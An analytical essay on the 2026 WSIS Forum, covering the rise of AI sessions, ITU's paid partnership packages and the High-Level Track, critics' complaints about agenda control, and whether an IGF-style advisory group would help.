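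Most of the growth came from outside the UN. More than 50 of the 78 AI sessions had neither a UN body nor a national government among their listed organisers. Their organisers included universities, companies such as TikTok, and small non-profits. AI was less prominent in the Forum organisers' own flagship panels, the Leaders TalkX sessions, which were short panels where ministers and other leaders gave prepared remarks. Two of the twelve had AI in the title, including "Artificial Intelligence: Policy, Ethics, and Global Cooperation". Most of the others followed the old Action Lines on subjects such as infrastructure and skills.

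This suggests that submitters proposed most of the AI sessions, although the organisers had helped create demand for them. ITU had included AI governance in its list of topics before the submissions came in, and holding AI for Good in the same week presumably attracted people who wanted to talk about AI.

Data governance has increasingly become part of the AI discussion. Nine of the 17 session titles on data in 2026 also mentioned AI, including "Better Data for AI – A Possible Task", a session UNCTAD and ITU organised with a UN statistics group and three governments. Other sessions treated data separately from AI, such as one on community data governance as an alternative to control by states or companies, run by three civil society groups, Tech Global Institute, Paradigm Initiative and InternetLab.

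AI and data governance ranked low, however, among entries for the 2026 WSIS Prizes, which recognise digital development projects. Of the 1,595 entries, 301 used AI or machine learning, which ranked ninth of the ten technologies ITU listed. Cybersecurity came first with 587, followed by data analytics with 499. ITU also matched the entries with five objectives of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Closing the digital divide came first with 766 entries, while responsible data governance came fourth with 458 and AI governance last with 358.

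These prize entries describe projects that people are carrying out, whereas submissions to the consultation propose subjects to discuss. The categories are also loose. More entries matched the AI governance objective than used AI, and the technology counts add up to over 4,000 because one project can use several technologies. Still, AI accounts for 19% of projects and 32% of session titles, which suggests that it takes up a larger share of the discussion in Geneva than of entrants' work at home.

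## Who controls the agenda: reserved slots, paid partnerships and the critics

For several years ITU described the Forum's programme as "completely crowdsourced". The phrase appears in the calls already quoted, in ITU's *Open Consultation Process on Shaping the Themes and Format* for 2018 and on its *Agenda* page for 2019. For 2021 and 2022 ITU switched to the milder "built on the basis of the submissions", but it returned to the older phrase in 2023. In its invitation to the 2026 Forum, ITU described the programme as "shaped through" the consultation.

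ITU's "completely" was never literally true, because the organisers and the UN's member states set some parts of the week regardless of what anyone submits. ITU may have meant only the workshops, most of which outsiders do supply. The parts they don't supply include the main-stage sessions, the ministerial sessions and the invitation-only meetings.

### The High-Level Track and the closed meetings

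Speakers in the High-Level Track request their slots separately from the workshops, and most of them qualify by rank. ITU's list of eligible people runs from heads of state and ministers to chief executives and civil society leaders. By early June 2026 ITU had confirmed 54 ministers and deputy ministers (53 on another of its slides) and 35 regulatory authorities. The same slides give no count of chief executives or civil society leaders.

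Some high-level meetings were by invitation only, including two-hour roundtables for ministers on the morning of Thursday 9 July and for regulators that afternoon. The consultation form asked what belonged in the high-level segment, so people without an invitation could still suggest subjects for these meetings.

There are decent reasons to hold these meetings in private. Regulators may speak more frankly without an audience, and a minister is more likely to travel to Geneva if other ministers will be there. The private meetings also take up only four hours in a week of several hundred sessions. The public part of the track matters more, because it uses the largest stage and runs at the same time as the workshops.

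UN bodies fill another part of the programme, partly because governments told them to. ITU's summary of the Forum's new mandate lists the High-Level Track, work on the Action Lines, an annual update on digital statistics, and meetings of the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which 31 UN bodies coordinate their work. The organisers could hardly drop these just because submitters preferred something else. One of the Action Line roundtables was also closed.

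The organisers share one job in the High-Level Track with people from outside the UN, who facilitate the Leaders TalkX panels. For the 2020 Forum, ITU asked the main stakeholder coordination bodies to nominate these facilitators. Of the eleven ITU named for 2026, four came from business groups or consultancies, including the International Chamber of Commerce. Three came from civil society (IT for Change, APC and Women At The Table), three from technical organisations, including the engineers' association IEEE, and one from the Commonwealth's telecommunications body.

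This is a real but limited concession. A facilitator can press a minister on a weak answer, but ITU's slides give facilitators no role in choosing the speakers, and a facilitator with several prepared statements to get through may not have time to press anyone.

### What partners pay for

Contributors can also get stage time by paying into the WSIS Fund in Trust, which ITU set up in 2011 to collect voluntary contributions for its WSIS work. ITU's *Invitation to contribute to the WSIS Fund in Trust* (2025) is a letter from Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin to governments, companies, civil society, academics and international organisations. She calls the contributions "instrumental" in organising the Forum. The letter includes a price list and is dated 23 December 2025, four weeks before the first consultation meeting.

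The table compares the 2026 packages with those in ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Partnership Packages*. The prices, in Swiss francs, were the same in both years.

| Package | Price (CHF) | Main-stage spotlight, 2025 | Main-stage spotlight, 2026 | Place in Leaders TalkX, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 250,000 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | Yes |
| Platinum | 150,000 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
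| Gold | 100,000 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Silver | 50,000 | None | None | Yes |
| Innovation ("Contributing" in 2025) | 30,000 | None | None | Yes |
| Supporting | On request | None | None | No |

The spotlights are the most eye-catching item but probably the least important. ITU offered one diamond package and two platinum ones for 2026, so if all three had sold, their spotlights would have taken 17 minutes of the week, plus three minutes for each gold partner. The place in Leaders TalkX matters more, because it puts the partner among ministers in a part of the programme that others enter by rank. All six packages also include a "Partner Insights" session, which the top three partners hold on the main stage. Partners therefore get a session with their package, while everyone else has to propose one without knowing whether it will be accepted.

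The remaining benefits mostly provide access and prestige. They include reserved seats at the opening, invitations to high-level social events, "golden pins" and, for the diamond partner, sponsorship of the gala dinner. None of these changes the timetable, though having ten guests at dinners with ministers is probably useful to a partner.

ITU's June slides list six partners with stands in the 2026 exhibition. Malaysia's communications regulator was the platinum partner, Saudi Arabia's was a gold partner, and IEEE had the innovation package. The supporting partners were Rwanda's utilities regulator, the Internet Society (a non-profit that promotes an open internet) and IFIP, the federation of computing societies. At list prices, the platinum, gold and innovation packages total 280,000 francs. Some of these six may have negotiated their price, and other partners may have paid without taking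 a stand.

None of the six contributors is a technology company. Three are state regulators, including the two biggest contributors, and three are non-profit bodies. A regulator's office already entitles it to request a high-level slot, so Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were paying more for prominence than for entry. A company or non-profit gains more from a package because its chief executive has a weaker claim to a seat beside a minister.

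Payment was evidently not a condition of being a facilitator. IEEE was both a partner and the employer or sponsor of a facilitator, which looks awkward, but none of the other ten facilitators' organisations is on the list of partners with stands.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 package document limits what partners may say on stage or excludes them from decisions on themes and speakers. ITU may have general sponsorship rules that apply here. If it doesn't, a reader of the price list has to trust the secretariat, which both deals with partners and assembles the programme. Nothing in the 2026 themes suggests that a partner bought one. The 2023 session on generative AI, which carried a "Supporting Partner" label, was timely and probably deserved its place anyway.

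ITU has already removed the most questionable partner benefit. In 2025, the diamond and platinum partners could moderate a Leaders TalkX panel, and so decide what to ask the other speakers. (ITU's table doesn't include this benefit for gold partners, but its detailed list for the gold package does.) The diamond partner was also recognized at the ministers' roundtable. The 2026 packages include neither benefit. They give partners slightly more speaking time and less control over what other people discuss, which seems an improvement.

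### Complaints about who gets the floor

IT for Change and the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, argued in February 2024 that spaces mixing all kinds of stakeholders can crowd out dissent. They asked for funding and guaranteed time for civil society. Their complaint about control of the agenda applies even if the secretariat accepts every proposal, because a small group may get its workshop while the ministers attend a different session.

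The organisers can point out that they have included these critics. ITU invited the coalition to submit a civil society statement to the 2024 event, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Statement to the Chairperson and Organizers*. In it, the coalition warned against "mercantile greed" and state repression, and called on the UN's Action Line facilitators to confront the concentration of market power. Anita Gurumurthy, IT for Change's director, has also moderated a WSIS session on the priorities of the global South, according to ITU's *WSIS+20* session page. By 2026 a colleague of Gurumurthy's was one of the eleven high-level facilitators.

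The organisers have not shut these critics out, but they have not met the two requests either. Registration is free and open to everyone, as CADE reported, but it doesn't cover flights, and a week in Geneva is expensive. The request for money goes back at least to the 2019 consultation. In its summary of that consultation, ITU recorded proposals to sponsor participants from less developed regions, along with a call for "more intensive civil society participation in the general sessions".

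The Forum has moved somewhat toward guaranteeing time for civil society and business. Its 2026 programme had a roundtable for each, the closest thing either group has to a reserved place. ITU's outline of the week doesn't include the length of the civil society roundtable or who chose its participants. Time with the ministers would be worth much more to these groups than the same amount of time among themselves.

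Philip Lee is general secretary of WACC, a Christian organisation that campaigns for communication rights. In *WSIS+20 in 2025*, Lee complained that the 2024 event had "intensive talking" but little exchange of differing opinions. Many plenary sessions consisted of three-minute statements with hardly any time for questions. Lee also objected to the "hierarchical" prominence of UN leaders and ministers, and wanted civil society organisations at the top of the agenda the following year.

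Critics of the three-minute statements mainly question whether the sessions are useful. The organisers' best defence is that they have many speakers to fit in. If each of the 89 ministers and regulators confirmed for 2026 spoke for three minutes, they would need almost four and a half hours; at ten minutes each, they would need nearly fifteen. Short statements can still leave room for discussion. Digital Watch's *Revamping Decision-Making in Digital Governance and the WSIS Framework* describes a WSIS session in which speakers had three minutes each and then took part in a discussion and answered questions. That format works with a handful of speakers, but not when the organisers want to give every visiting minister a turn, so a livelier High-Level Track would mean that some ministers don't get to speak.

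Lee's objection to hierarchy is about control. Lee proposed that ITU invite four groups to lead the discussions from the start: APC, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Alliance on Media and Gender, and IT for Change. APC and IT for Change supplied facilitators in 2026, which partly answers the objection, but facilitators guide panels that ITU has already planned. But the proposal would replace one privileged list with another, and WACC has ties to three of the four groups on the new one. It belongs to the Global Digital Justice Forum, describes APC as a partner, and ran a session with the media and gender alliance at the 2024 event. The new list might be fairer, since ministers have plenty of other places to meet, but it would be no more crowdsourced.

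### Complaints about whether the Forum is useful

The Internet Society's criticism is about results. In *The Need to Reimagine the WSIS Forum*, Gahnberg (2026) credits the organisers with running "an engaging event on limited resources", but argues that the Forum has moved away from its core job of reviewing progress on the Action Lines. The sessions meant for this review have short slots and compete with many others, while the High-Level Track takes up much of the agenda. Splitting the 2026 Forum between two venues, in a week full of AI events, made the Forum look secondary.

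Gahnberg wants to rebuild the week around "roadmaps" for the Action Lines, with targets and indicators. In the UN review, governments asked the responsible agencies to write these roadmaps, and the first are due in 2027. The indicators should measure people connected or equipment installed, not the number of workshops held. There would be fewer workshops, each tied to a specific commitment or gap, and ministers would have to respond to the evidence. A week after Gahnberg's article, the Internet Society (2026) said it would keep pressing for a more focused Forum. Before the event, the Global Network Initiative had similarly asked for concrete outcomes over general dialogue, as CADE's *The Global Network Initiative calls for action-focused, rights-based approach* reports.

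The organisers have accepted part of this. Their 2026 timetable included sessions to develop and present the roadmaps. According to a report on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, measurable implementation was the week's main theme, and UN agencies are preparing a single resource to track who is doing what under each Action Line. The report also describes some Action Lines, such as C1 on the role of governments, as so broad that progress on them is hard to measure.

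If the organisers adopted Gahnberg's plan in full, it would also change who controls the agenda. They would hold fewer workshops and reject more proposals, and those that matched no indicator would be obvious candidates for refusal. Gahnberg denies that this is a retreat from inclusion, arguing that the number of workshops is a poor measure of dialogue and that all stakeholders should help write and review the roadmaps. The argument depends on that second point, because if UN agencies wrote the indicators alone, the Forum would become more useful but less open.

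The Internet Society was a supporting partner of the Forum it criticised, so a partnership evidently doesn't buy silence.

The Internet Governance Project, a small university-based group founded in 2004 to support participation in the original summit, takes a more radical view. Before the 2025 IGF, it argued that WSIS "has served its purpose and should end". It believes that the disputes that gave rise to WSIS, mostly over who should run the internet's naming system, are over, and that powerful states now fight elsewhere over chips, data and AI. It also argues that putting UN processes at the centre suggests that everyone else needs governments' approval.

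Governments responded in December 2025 by renewing WSIS for another decade. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a blog post by an adviser to the review behind that decision, reports that many governments, especially in the global South, have found the WSIS framework valuable for organising their digital policies. They largely wanted to keep things as they were. The adviser also sees "obvious limitations" in keeping a twenty-year-old arrangement when the technology has changed so much.

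This support settles whether WSIS will continue, but it won't persuade the Internet Governance Project, which complains that states have too much say. The group warned that UN forums will be "hollowed out" if they don't compete for people's time, but the 700 inputs to the 2026 consultation suggest that this hasn't happened so far. Governments can also value the Forum highly without its agenda being open, and some may value it because they are guaranteed a place on stage.

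### Would an advisory group help?

The organisers' latest response to their critics is the Multistakeholder Consultation Group, which they announced before the 2026 Forum and have since set up. UNGIS lists 92 members from governments, companies, civil society, academia and the technical community, including Gurumurthy and a senior adviser at APC. UNGIS says the group's purpose is to foster dialogue, and its announcement gives the group no role in choosing the Forum's sessions or speakers. For now, then, the group addresses the complaint that UN agencies don't listen, but not complaints about the programme.

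The IGF has gone further. Since 2006, a Multistakeholder Advisory Group appointed by the UN secretary-general has advised on its programme and schedule. According to the IGF's guidance for the 2026 nominations, governments may hold up to 40% of the seats, and civil society, business and the technical community share the rest equally. Members serve one-year terms, for at most three years in a row, and about a third change each year. The 2026 group has 40 members, 18 of them new, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Renewed and MAG Chair Appointed* (2026). The IGF still consults the public, and the group's first meeting of the year, in Nairobi in June, was held alongside open consultations, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparatory process begins with open consultations and MAG meeting*.

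At the WSIS Forum, a group like this would involve named people from outside the UN in the steps between submission and scheduling. They could ask the secretariat why it had merged or refused a proposal, and press it to publish the selection rules that submitters currently lack. Unlike individual submitters, they could also look at the whole programme, including how much of the main stage goes to ministers and partners.

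An advisory group would not by itself make the process fair, because somebody has to choose its members. When the UN renewed the IGF's group in 2017 without adding any civil society members, civil society organisations protested. In *Transparency and Diversity in the 2017 MAG Renewal*, a post on Legally India, a research centre at National Law University Delhi notes that it had already criticised the selection for its lack of transparency and geographic diversity. An advisory group doesn't abolish privileges for important guests either. The IGF had had one for almost twenty years when the Internet Governance Project called on it to have "no more segregated 'VIPs'". Nor does an advisory group guarantee that a forum stays relevant. *IGF Paper beyond permanence*, which came out of a webinar held in April 2026 by one of the IGF group's working groups, warns that the IGF's new permanent status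 could entrench its existing limitations.

The IGF's proportions might not suit the WSIS Forum. Under them, governments could hold 40% of the seats, though they sent 29% of the 2026 submissions, and intergovernmental organisations would be observers. The UN agencies that now run much of the programme would lose influence, and they might reasonably object that the General Assembly gave them the work on the Action Lines.

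Such a group would also be a burden, mainly because of the time it would take. The UN announced the IGF's 2026 group on 18 May, and the group first met on 24 June, less than six months before the December meeting it was advising on. A similar delay would be awkward for the WSIS Forum, because its secretariat had just under fourteen weeks between the 31 March deadline in ITU's invitation and the start of the 2026 Forum. Staff would also have to collect nominations, balance the membership by region and gender, and prepare papers for the members.

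The group's cost would depend mainly on travel. If a trip to Geneva cost 2,500 francs a person, bringing in 40 members once would cost 100,000 francs, the price of one gold partnership. Online meetings would avoid most of that cost. Paying for the group from the Fund in Trust would be possible but unwise, because partners would then be financing the people meant to monitor them. The IGF isn't an example of secure funding. It has described itself as operating outside the UN budget with a small secretariat, though its new permanent status may change that.

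A cheaper option would be to give the job to a panel drawn from the 92 people UNGIS has already recruited. They could meet online after the form closes, review the proposals the secretariat intends to refuse, and comment on the draft timetable for the main stage. The panel would need a clear mandate and a rule that members don't judge proposals from their own organisations. That rule could be awkward to apply because so many people in the group regularly submit proposals.
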